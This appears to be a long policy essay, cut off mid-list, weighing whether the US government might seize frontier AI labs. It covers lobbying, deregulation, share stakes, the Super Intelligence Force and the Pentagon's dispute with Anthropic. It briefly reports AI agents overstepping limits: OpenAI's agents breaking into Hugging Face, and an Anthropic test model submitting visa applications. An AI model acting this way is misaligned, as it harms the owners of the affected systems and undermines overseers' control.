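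There is some evidence that this has begun. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the government restricted access to two Anthropic models, and treats tighter American control as one reason for the appeal of open weights. The timing doesn't prove that customers moved because of the restrictions, since GLM-5.2 also offered similar capabilities for as little as a quarter of the price of the leading American models, which would have attracted customers anyway.

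If many foreign customers did switch, the labs would lose revenue that pays for their chips. The United States would also lose influence over how other countries use AI, which is one of the main things a government might hope to gain from controlling the labs.

All of this assumes that Chinese companies keep publishing their best work. The Cairo Review notes that Beijing has far more power over its private firms than Washington has, through cybersecurity reviews, registration rules and the allocation of computing power. If Chinese officials decided that models like GLM-5.3 were too useful to give away, they could end most of the releases quickly. Copies already downloaded would still work, but they would fall further behind each month. The sceptics' argument would then depend much more on Ergo and its successors, which come from Amazon, a company under US jurisdiction.

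## How far the industry's political influence protects it

Amazon, Nvidia and the leading labs can hire any lobbyist in Washington, and their chief executives can usually get a meeting with the president. Those who doubt a takeover will happen think this influence would protect the companies. The security agencies would need the president's support, often money from Congress, and sometimes the Commerce Department's legal powers, so the industry might stop a takeover by winning over just one of the three.

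The industry's influence could discourage a takeover in several ways. An official who came from the industry may argue against a seizure before the idea reaches the president. A member of Congress may vote against funding one because AI companies could fund an opponent at the next election. A president who watches the stock market may not want to alarm investors in AI companies. A general whose staff use a lab's model every day may not want to disrupt the lab.

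### Lobbying and campaign money

The labs spend fairly little on lobbying. In their federal disclosures for 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million, up from $1.76 million and $720,000 the year before. Nvidia reported close to $5 million, up from $640,000 in 2024. Meta, which lobbies on much besides AI, reported about $26 million. About every four minutes, the four biggest cloud companies spend as much on data centres and equipment as the two labs together spent on lobbying in all of 2025. The industry could therefore afford to lobby far more if it felt threatened.

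The industry puts more money into election campaigns, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Meta set up its own committees for state elections.

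The precedent is Fairshake, a group of cryptocurrency super PACs that spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections. About $40 million of that went towards defeating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of crypto who chaired the banking committee. Brown lost, and in July 2025 Congress passed a digital currency law that the industry wanted. He might well have lost anyway, since Trump won Ohio by 11 points, but other politicians could see that opposing the industry might put their seats at risk.

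AI companies have had less success in Congress. In 2025 several of them supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws in the Republican budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill failed in December. President Trump then signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave the industry part of what Congress had refused but made its protection depend heavily on him.

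The November 2026 midterms probably did not make Congress friendlier to the industry, but the results are weak evidence for or against a takeover. Voters who dislike data centres don't necessarily want the NSA to run OpenAI, and the super PACs campaigned mainly about regulation.

### Former industry figures in government

Several people have moved from the industry into the government. David Sacks was a venture capitalist before he became Trump's first adviser on AI. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, came from Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI policy. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, appointed Andreessen Horowitz's co-founder Marc Andreessen to one of its boards, along with Blake Masters, a protégé of the investor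 Peter Thiel.

These people probably make a seizure less likely, because most of them distrust government ownership. Lichtenberg reports that the White House repeatedly rebuffed Republican lawmakers who wanted to constrain the industry over job losses and child safety. These people's influence has clear limits, though. Sacks publicly attacked nationalisation in June, and within hours Trump was talking warmly about government stakes in the labs.

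A background in industry also doesn't make an official loyal to every company in it. Emil Michael, a former senior Uber executive, spoke of using export controls again on uncooperative companies. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, xAI and defence start-ups, some of which would gain if the Pentagon turned against Anthropic. Links to a lab that is out of favour can count against a person, as Collin Burns found at CAISI.

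### Dependence on the labs

Officials rarely say that they hold back because they depend on the companies, so this is harder to show. The financial dependence is real. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* mentions an AI sell-off that had pushed the S&P 500 share index into a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its peak. A president might well put off a seizure to avoid making such a fall worse. But if a collapse came anyway and the labs needed a rescue, a seizure would become more likely.

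The agencies' dependence on the models also creates conflicting incentives. An official who needs Claude for classified work has reason not to harm Anthropic, but also to want a guarantee that Anthropic can't withdraw the model.

### The national champions programme

The Commerce Department's American AI Exports Program comes closest to a formal alliance between the government and the industry. Companies form groups that offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data, models, security and applications. The programme works like this:

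1. The department asks for proposals. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* gives the first window as 90 days from 1 April 2026.
2. Groups of companies apply. The department counted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).
3. Officials review each package and decide whether promoting it serves the national interest.
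4. Approved groups get faster decisions on export licences and priority for federal credit.
5. American officials offer the packages to foreign buyers, as what the U.S. Department of Commerce calls a "menu".

In November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was preparing to name more than two dozen companies as "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*. But in the department's own Federal Register notice, the heading "National Champion Enterprises" covers foreign companies that might join an American group.

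The programme gives the Commerce Department a reason to oppose a takeover. Its officials are trying to persuade foreign ministries to build on American AI, which would be harder if the NSA controlled a lab. The department has 78 applications to process and a list of companies to promote, so it is likely to make that point to the president.

The benefits also give officials leverage, because officials can slow a company's licences or refuse it credit. Anthropic's place on the November list shows that a company can quarrel with the Pentagon and still be useful to the Commerce Department. Boeing has long received similar help through loans and guarantees from the Export-Import Bank, which finances foreign purchases of American goods. Boeing stayed private, but it still needs the government's permission to sell a new airliner.

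### How the chip industry lost an argument

The best evidence about the industry's influence comes from Nvidia, because its sales to China put a rich company in conflict with people worried about security. The industry was doing well in the spring of 2026. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 advanced chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD to companies with Chinese ties, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million the two companies had asked to sell. The chips were Nvidia's H200 and a roughly comparable AMD model, both powerful but not the best available.

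At least 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%, were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all identified by the Pentagon as having ties to the Chinese military. The companies may not have received the chips. Nvidia says it made only limited shipments, and it has since stopped them. Still, security officials would have been very unlikely to choose those customers.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres full of Nvidia chips, is a clearer example. US officials are investigating whether it diverted chips to China, which it denies. Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that his department, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US trade representative had agreed for months that Megaspeed should go on the export blacklist, "but Commerce has the pen". Commerce was therefore able to delay a measure that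 the Pentagon wanted. Nvidia's influence may not have been the reason, since the Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had been reluctant to anger Beijing during trade negotiations.

This protection disappeared quickly in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down amid allegations of an affair with a Megaspeed executive. The Treasury and the National Security Council were writing that month's rule on remote access, and Commerce no longer had any real control over the drafting. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November, the same day Huang returned to his job. Bessent had meanwhile said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions.

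The industry's influence delayed controls for months, then gave way within weeks. This is a problem for the sceptics, because Aschenbrenner and the Harrises both expect a takeover to follow a sudden shock. But the White House responded to this shock with a licensing rule and a blacklisting, and nobody seems to have proposed seizing Nvidia.

### Companies on opposite sides

The industry's members disagree about what they want, so it is not the single lobby that the argument from influence assumes. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards on AI. Leading the Future, which has received money from OpenAI's president, wants a single national framework that would override state laws. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposes broad federal preemption of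 state AI laws.

Influence protects the industry much better than it protects any particular company, because companies can also use it against each other. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reportedly raised the concern that led to the order against Fable 5. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's falling out with it. If the state seized every lab at once, they would all have reason to resist, but if it moved against one, the others could pick up its customers and staff.

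### Labs that ask for state power

Some of the most influential people in the industry now want more government control over it. On 30 November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for companies at the frontier. He had already argued that labs must slow down in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises his five proposals:

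- Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, as well as before they release it. They would also report serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside testers with a government licence, would test models for dangers in biology, cyber security, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
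- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier lab with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before a lab could use it to build its successors, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
- An agency such as CAISI would set capability thresholds. A lab whose model crossed one without matching improvements in safety could not train or deploy it.

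Amodei's law would cover internal use of models, which a veto over public releases would not. It would go well beyond both the voluntary White House accord that Anthropic signed in September and what the company does by choice. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for research, according to Scripps News.

His proposal would still not be a takeover. Regulators could stop work, but they couldn't tell a lab what to build, and the agency he suggests is civilian. A competent civilian regulator might even make a takeover less likely, because officials would have another way to deal with a dangerous model. The risk is that security officials would steer the regulator, as they did over the chip rule, and so gain the power to stop a training run.

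Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay on the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proposes shared safety standards among the labs. It doesn't propose a government veto, though Il Foglio reports that Altman favours a federal framework and more state involvement. Brockman is one of the main donors to Leading the Future. Supporting shared limits is compatible with paying for campaigns against strict state laws, but the combination suggests that OpenAI would like a large part in writing the rules.

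Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes Amodei's plan as more detailed than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. It also reports that people in the industry continue to warn that the newest models are becoming too powerful to control. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think the plan is too weak, and have a bill to ban AI that humans can't control.

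Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) raises a different objection to the September essay. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the public should let the industry police itself, particularly on the advice of Amodei, whose company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. There are reasons to think Amodei is sincere. His rules would exempt smaller companies, so they wouldn't keep out start-ups, and a leading lab would usually be the first to reach a threshold. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei considers this delay substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

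The argument from influence assumes that rich companies will use their access to keep the state out. Anthropic has money, a popular product and shareholders, but its chief executive, whatever his motives, is using that position to ask Congress for a regulator that could halt his own work.

### Whether the labs bring nationalisation on themselves

Lichtenberg reported in June 2026 that Alex Karp of Palantir had been telling technology executives for six months "we're going to be nationalized". Karp objected to companies that fire people for ordinary reasons and then attribute the layoffs to AI because investors like the story. He said a boss who does this might as well sign up to Sanders's manifesto. Lichtenberg counts more than 142,000 technology layoffs in 2026 up to that point, with several companies citing AI investment.

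According to Il Foglio, Karp claimed on CNBC in September that Anthropic and OpenAI want the state involved to shift legal liability, for example over copyright, and to steady their finances while open-weight models undercut them. He said many of Palantir's clients would end up suing the labs unless nationalisation came first.

The point about liability has some legal basis. If a contractor uses a copyrighted work for the government, with the government's authorisation, a federal statute allows the copyright owner to claim money only from the government and not to get an order stopping the use. But that would cover only work for the government, and not obviously what the labs had already done for their commercial products. Karp's theory also fits Anthropic badly, because Amodei's outline says regulation should not exempt companies from civil liability.

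In a June post, David Sacks argued that the Sanders bill for public ownership was the result of the lab heads Altman and Amodei hyping AI's risks without explaining its benefits. He wrote that they had begun to walk back their predictions of mass unemployment, but had already damaged public trust. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, quotes him as saying that he could almost support the bill on those grounds. He didn't, because he feared that a government AI could monitor Americans, rewrite history and make benefits depend on approved behaviour.

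Sacks overstates the executives' influence on public opinion. People can see layoffs and data centres without reading Amodei, and OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face. He also leaves out that at least one lab had invited government involvement. Ma reports that Altman first proposed government shareholding to Trump in early 2025, more than a year before Sanders announced his bill.

Karp and Sacks are probably right that public anger could overwhelm the industry's lobbying. But the danger they describe comes mostly from voters and Congress, who might want a share of the profits or protection for jobs. An intelligence service that wanted to run a lab would have other reasons, and a bill like Sanders's would not give it what it wanted.

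### Influence over the terms of control

The drug industry spends more on federal lobbying than any other. It got faster FDA reviews, but companies still need the agency's permission to sell their drugs. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees for reviewing their drugs, and in return the agency committed to deadlines.

The AI industry's successes look similar. According to Lichtenberg, Trump backed out of signing a reportedly stronger order on AI in the spring, then signed the voluntary one in June. Nvidia kept part of its Chinese business for most of a year. Nobody outside the White House knows how much lobbying contributed to the weaker order, but the companies would have preferred it.

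If an agency gained control, the companies might stop resisting. Lockheed Martin and Boeing use their strong lobbies to win bigger Pentagon contracts, not to escape Pentagon supervision. If a national project began to pay most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's bills, their lobbyists would probably defend its budget.

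## Deregulation since 2025 and the interventions beside it

The sceptics' sixth and last reason is that the politicians in power favour deregulation. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has removed federal rules on AI and tried to stop the states from writing their own. Sceptics infer that officials who object to requiring safety reports from AI companies will not take those companies over.

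The president's attitude supports these arguments. Aschenbrenner expects frightened officials to order a takeover, but Trump doesn't sound frightened. He has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. In a September interview with TIME (2026), he said that regulation could put companies out of business and that "we're winning against the world by a lot". If he thinks private labs are beating China, he has little reason to replace their managers.

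### Two years of orders

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office. Three days later he told agencies to review everything they had done under it and to undo whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. This is some of the best evidence for the sceptics, because Biden's reporting rules already applied a security law, the Defense Production Act, to frontier labs, and Trump dropped them.

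The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is more mixed. Many of its recommendations, which number more than 90, would loosen controls. They include removing federal rules that hinder AI, encouraging open-weight models and steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome laws. But the plan also has a security side:

- CAISI should test frontier models for national-security risks.
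- The government should build high-security data centres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies.
- The Pentagon should sign agreements with cloud companies that give it priority access to computing power in a national emergency.

The agreements with cloud companies would give the government much of what it could get by requisition under the Defense Production Act. So the officials who wrote the administration's main deregulatory document also wanted the armed forces to have priority access to private data centres, and they evidently saw no contradiction between this and deregulation.

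In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up science with AI, in an order that compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The programme connects federal research data to the national laboratories' supercomputers, and the AI companies take part as partners. The comparison was rhetorical, since the order left the companies' own research alone.

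The December 2025 order against state AI laws told the Justice Department to sue over them. It also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones and to withhold some broadband grants from the states that had them. The order asked for a bill to replace state rules with a single national standard, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. Companies would face fewer rules under this order, but only the federal government would be able to write them, and a later president could use that power to write strict ones.

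The administration found frontier models harder to deal with. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says his team will ‘look into’ US taking stake in AI*, the White House scheduled a signing ceremony for an order on 21 May 2026 and then abruptly cancelled it. Trump said he didn't want to weaken the United States in its competition with China. The version he signed in early June asks developers to submit their most capable models for government cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release. White House factions had weakened it while fighting over how much to regulate, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Blindsides CEO Buddies With Plan for Wild Power Grab*. The order creates no licences, and companies can legally refuse the tests.

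The leading labs have taken part anyway. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department manages the tests and has already run them on top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The order against Fable 5 followed within days, so companies had reason to doubt how voluntary the tests were.

### An accord modelled on company accounts

The six companies that signed the White House accord on 29 September promised to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as designed, and to stop their models from breaking into other systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

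The accord resembles US law on company accounts. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which makes listed companies assess their internal financial controls and puts a board committee in charge of the outside auditor. It also created a body that inspects the auditors. The accord includes similar controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no statute requires them and nobody inspects the auditors.

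Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and previously worked at Andreessen Horowitz, told Curi that this is stronger than it looks. He and other officials think that outside audits and reports to boards have consequences under securities law that rival those of government oversight. Their reasoning is presumably that a company may face fraud claims if it assures investors that its models are under control after an auditor has told the board otherwise. That is a real threat to Anthropic, which now has public shareholders, and a weaker one to OpenAI, which is still private, although fraud rules also cover private share sales. But securities law lets shareholders sue over money they have lost, and it usually doesn't help a hospital that a rogue model has attacked.

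The accord gives the security agencies no role in any of this. If it were the administration's only policy, the sceptics' inference would look quite safe.

### Shares in Intel and talk of shares in the labs

The same administration has been unusually willing to take stakes in companies. In August 2025 the government paid $8.9 billion for 433.3 million new shares in the chipmaker Intel, at $20.47 each, which gave it just under 10% of the company, according to Financial Express' *Trump asked Intel for 10% of the company*. About $5.7 billion of the money was unused grant funding under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and the remaining $3.2 billion came from other programmes, according to NDTV's *Trump Says US Should Have Taken Bigger Stake In Intel*. Because the money came from existing programmes, the administration didn't have to ask Congress for more.

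The government's stake in Intel carries almost no power. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that the government got no seat on the board. Intel announced that the government would also vote with the directors on nearly everything. The government can buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority control of its factories, which discourages Intel from selling them.

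Trump considers the Intel deal a triumph and has said he should have asked for more. He put the profit at $50 billion in June and at $60–70 billion in July. Intel's market value was about $547 billion when NDTV reported on the deal, so a 10% stake was worth roughly $55 billion and his lower figure was about right.

He began talking about the AI companies in the same way in June. Aboard Air Force One, according to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026), he said he had discussed with all of them the idea that "pieces could be given to the American public". The Daily Beast reports that some of the chief executives were surprised to hear he planned to meet them about it. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government a 5% stake, which would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's valuation of $852 billion. Altman was leading the effort, and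 Financial Express says he hoped to ease tensions with an administration that had reportedly delayed some advanced models.

Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic, according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). In a TIME interview in September, Trump said no when asked whether he would nationalise the labs. When asked why the government didn't take shares in them, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

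Two other deals from 2025 show how much the terms matter. The government let the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel only after obtaining a "golden share", which pays nothing but lets the president veto certain decisions. The Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which mines rare earths, metals used in strong magnets.

| Company or proposal | State's share | Who holds it | What the holder can decide |
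|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Steel | One golden share | The president | Can block moves such as relocating the headquarters or shifting production abroad |
| MP Materials | About 15% | The Pentagon | Also guarantees the company a minimum price for ten years |
| Intel | Just under 10% | The Commerce Department | Almost nothing |
| OpenAI, reported talks | 5% | Possibly a public fund | Not settled |
| Senator Sanders's bill | 50% of the top AI companies | A public fund | Would have seats on the boards |

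Most of these arrangements give the security agencies nothing. A government stake in OpenAI like the one in Intel might even make a takeover slightly less likely, because the government would lose money if it scared away the company's customers or staff.

MP Materials shows that a security agency can become a shareholder when it badly needs a product, although the company's managers still run the mine. The U.S. Steel model, a golden share, would be more worrying for the sceptics. A golden share in a lab could let its holder veto foreign sales, new owners or the release of a model, and it would cost the Treasury almost nothing. If the Pentagon held one, it would have much of the control that a takeover would give it, without needing a new law. Reports of talks with OpenAI do not mention a golden share.

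### Public ownership in Congress and outside it

Senator Sanders's bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would make the top AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund, which would share out the gains. Dlouhy, Hordern and Ghaffary report in *Trump signals interest in US govt holding stakes in leading AI companies* that Republicans greeted the bill sceptically, and that OpenAI had called for a public wealth fund in April, before Sanders did. OpenAI wanted companies to donate the shares, so they could give much less than half.

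The Sanders bill could come close to nationalisation, since a holder of half the votes can usually block whatever it dislikes and may be able to choose a company's directors. But the fund is meant to redistribute wealth. Its own directors would answer to politicians who had promised voters dividends, and would have as much reason to oppose secret military work as to support it.

Another Senate bill names nationalisation outright. In September 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would work roughly like this:

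1. The Energy Department would set up a programme to test advanced AI systems.
2. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, weights and training details on request.
3. A developer that released a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.
4. Within about a year, the energy secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. It would include options for dealing with superintelligence if it seemed likely to arrive, and nationalisation is one of the options that the bill mentions.

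The bill doesn't order a nationalisation, and it has not become law, but a Republican senator was willing to put the word in it eight months after Trump repealed Biden's rules. The department named in the bill, Energy, is civilian, but it designs and maintains American nuclear weapons and has its own intelligence office. If Congress wanted to put a secret AI project outside the Pentagon, Energy would be the obvious place.

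Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders want the state to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them, but a lab under the NSA would be close to the opposite of what they have in mind. They have argued for years for "public AI", meaning models that public bodies build and run for citizens, partly as a check on corporate and government power.

Counting every call for public ownership as a sign of a coming takeover therefore groups together people who would fight each other over the result. Such calls make nationalisation less taboo. A president who wanted to give the NSA control of a lab could borrow the advocates' language but would lose most of their support.

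### Whether hostility to regulation rules out security control

A government that dislikes civilian regulation can still give its security agencies power over an industry, as the Reagan administration did with computers. Ronald Reagan came to office promising to cut regulation, but in 1984 he signed a directive that gave the NSA a leading role in protecting government computers, including unclassified ones, and allowed it to advise private companies. Two years later his national security adviser, John Poindexter, broadened the kinds of unclassified information that the policy covered. Officials also visited companies that sold access to commercial databases to ask how they might restrict what foreigners could see.

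Reagan's dislike of regulation did not prevent this. Companies, librarians and members of Congress objected, the White House withdrew Poindexter's policy in 1987, and Congress passed the Computer Security Act the same year. The act made a civilian body, the National Bureau of Standards, responsible for protecting unclassified federal systems. The bureau is now NIST, which houses CAISI.

Support for deregulation is compatible with support for intervention. A deregulator who objects to officials slowing companies down for the sake of consumers, workers or fairness may not object to officials acting against China. Trump told TIME that he wanted to keep winning, and that aim could justify leaving the labs alone this year and commandeering their data centres next year.

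Trump's dislike of regulation doesn't keep him out of companies' internal affairs either. The commentator thezvi writes in *AI #196* that Trump intervened to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive after the market fell in November. The account is one line long and doesn't explain what Trump did. If it is accurate, a president who opposes AI regulation helped choose the head of the company that designs most of the world's AI chips.

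Deregulation may even make heavy-handed intervention more likely. An administration with a competent civilian regulator could respond to a dangerous model by ordering more tests or attaching conditions to its release. Without one, officials have to use the legal powers they already hold, the strongest of which are national-security powers. The June events fit this explanation, because the administration had just chosen a voluntary system when it used export controls.

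The sceptics have a stronger case if they argue only that deregulatory politics makes the administration unlikely to build a large permanent institution to run AI labs. Such an institution would need a law, money and staff, and an administration that keeps CAISI so small is not preparing to create one. This is a good reason to doubt the standing project that Aschenbrenner describes, but a poor reason to rule out a series of improvised orders, each of which an official can present as an exception.

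The administration is also divided over oversight. Curi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, have quietly encouraged some of it. David Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael are wary of anything that might slow the companies or reduce competition. If the security agencies were trying to take over the labs, one would expect Michael to favor oversight. He still wants companies to do what the government asks, as his remarks about export controls made clear, but he seems more interested in having obedient suppliers than in running the companies.

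### An intelligence chief in charge

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its name comes from his recent decision that the government should say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Michael, Kupor and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as leaders alongside Clayton, who chairs the group. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Bessent. The group reports to Trump and Wiles.

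It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle the technology, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The period ends around 12 February 2027. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, handle the accord. Michael is building a system through which labs would warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). The president's science advisers will report on risks to critical infrastructure, biological risks, and the problem of keeping models under control. Sacks and Michael Kratsios jointly chair the president's advisory council on science and technology, so if the council writes the report, a sceptic of regulation will help oversee it.

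The group's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The group's leaders responded by warning all the companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility". The group discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, Stan reports, citing Bloomberg.

A president can set up a committee with a social media post, but the post can't give it legal power over companies, so the Force has only the powers its members already hold. The FTC can demand documents and sue companies that deceive their customers, and the Pentagon can cancel contracts. None of the Force's four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which runs the model tests and administers export controls. This may matter less than it seems, because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote November's chip rule for Commerce.

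On 3 December members of the Force met the six companies that had signed the accord. According to CNA, the companies agreed to announce by the end of the month how they would monitor their models in critical areas, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The two sides also discussed recent discoveries by AI companies related to cryptography, and repeated the government's view that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

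That reassurance slightly supports the sceptics. The NSA fought hard over encryption in the 1990s, so an AI result that affected encryption would be a strong candidate to provoke a takeover. The visible response was a calming statement after a meeting about auditors, though the agency may have done more in secret.

Clayton's appointment is weaker evidence of a takeover than his title suggests. Congress created the post of director of national intelligence after the attacks of September 2001 to coordinate the intelligence agencies. The director sets their priorities and shapes their budgets, but the NSA belongs to the Pentagon and doesn't take its daily orders from him. Clayton is a lawyer who used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which may explain why he is comfortable with a policy of audits and board committees. Trump also told reporters in June, before Clayton took the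 post, that he wouldn't mind cutting the office's staff, which he probably wouldn't say if he planned to run the AI industry from there.

Still, his appointment gives the security agencies two things they lacked, information and the first chance to advise the president in a crisis. The Harrises say American agencies lack information, but under Michael's reporting system the labs themselves would tell a defence official when something went wrong. If a lab reported next spring that someone had stolen its best model, the intelligence director and the Pentagon's technology chief would already be running the group that advised the president, and they would probably see the theft as a matter for their own agencies.

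Neither advantage lets an agency decide what a lab trains. Kupor told Curi that the group might recommend dividing AI regulation among several federal agencies. Such a recommendation would be evidence against a takeover. A recommendation that the labs must report to the intelligence director, or that the Pentagon must approve access to the strongest models, would be evidence for one.

### What the midterms change

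The Democratic gains in November don't affect the orders, the accord or the Force, because all of them come from President Trump, who stays in office until January 2029. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, so Senators Sanders and Hawley would have to introduce theirs again. Trump could veto either bill, and the Democrats are far short of the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override him.

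With more Democrats, Congress is even less likely to fund a state project on Aschenbrenner's scale. Any committee the Democrats control could demand the unpublished framework for testing frontier models, or call Clayton to explain what his group does with the labs' reports. Congress can also move a job from the NSA to a civilian agency, as it did with the Computer Security Act, though Reagan signed that law and Trump might not sign a similar one.

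A hostile Congress may also push Trump towards measures that need no vote. He can threaten a lab with export controls, change the terms of its contracts or ask it for shares. The government bought its stake in Intel with money that Congress had already approved for something else. So the midterms probably make a large public project less likely without much changing the chance of improvised control.

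The argument from deregulation also depends on who is president, and Trump's term ends in January 2029, soon after the period in which Aschenbrenner expects the project to start. The Kalshi market on government control runs to 2030, and the expert survey's estimate of a state-led project runs to 2035. A president elected in 2028 could inherit the incident reports, the priority agreements with cloud companies and the precedent of using export controls on a model, without sharing Trump's dislike of regulation.

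## Two tests in 2026: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the order against Fable 5

In 2026 the US government twice tried to override a frontier lab, Anthropic, and the two cases show what measures officials used when a lab obstructed them. In February the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its model, Claude. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, and the company switched the models off for everyone.

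### What the Pentagon wanted

Anthropic was already a trusted military supplier. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. National-security users had their own version, Claude Gov, with looser rules than the public one. They could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human making the decision.

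Those two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude Gov to do, and it had no technical way to stop a use it objected to.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for weapons, given the harm a mistake could do.

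The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in either use, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. The practical disagreement was therefore small, and the argument was mostly about who should decide. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes the Pentagon's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty in military operations if it keeps control over lawful uses. As an example, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

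A commander has good reason to dislike that arrangement. But Anthropic could not have enforced its limits during an operation, and Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The ultimatum

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He then set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by then, he would do one of two things:

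- label the company a "supply chain risk", and shut it out of work with the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies; or
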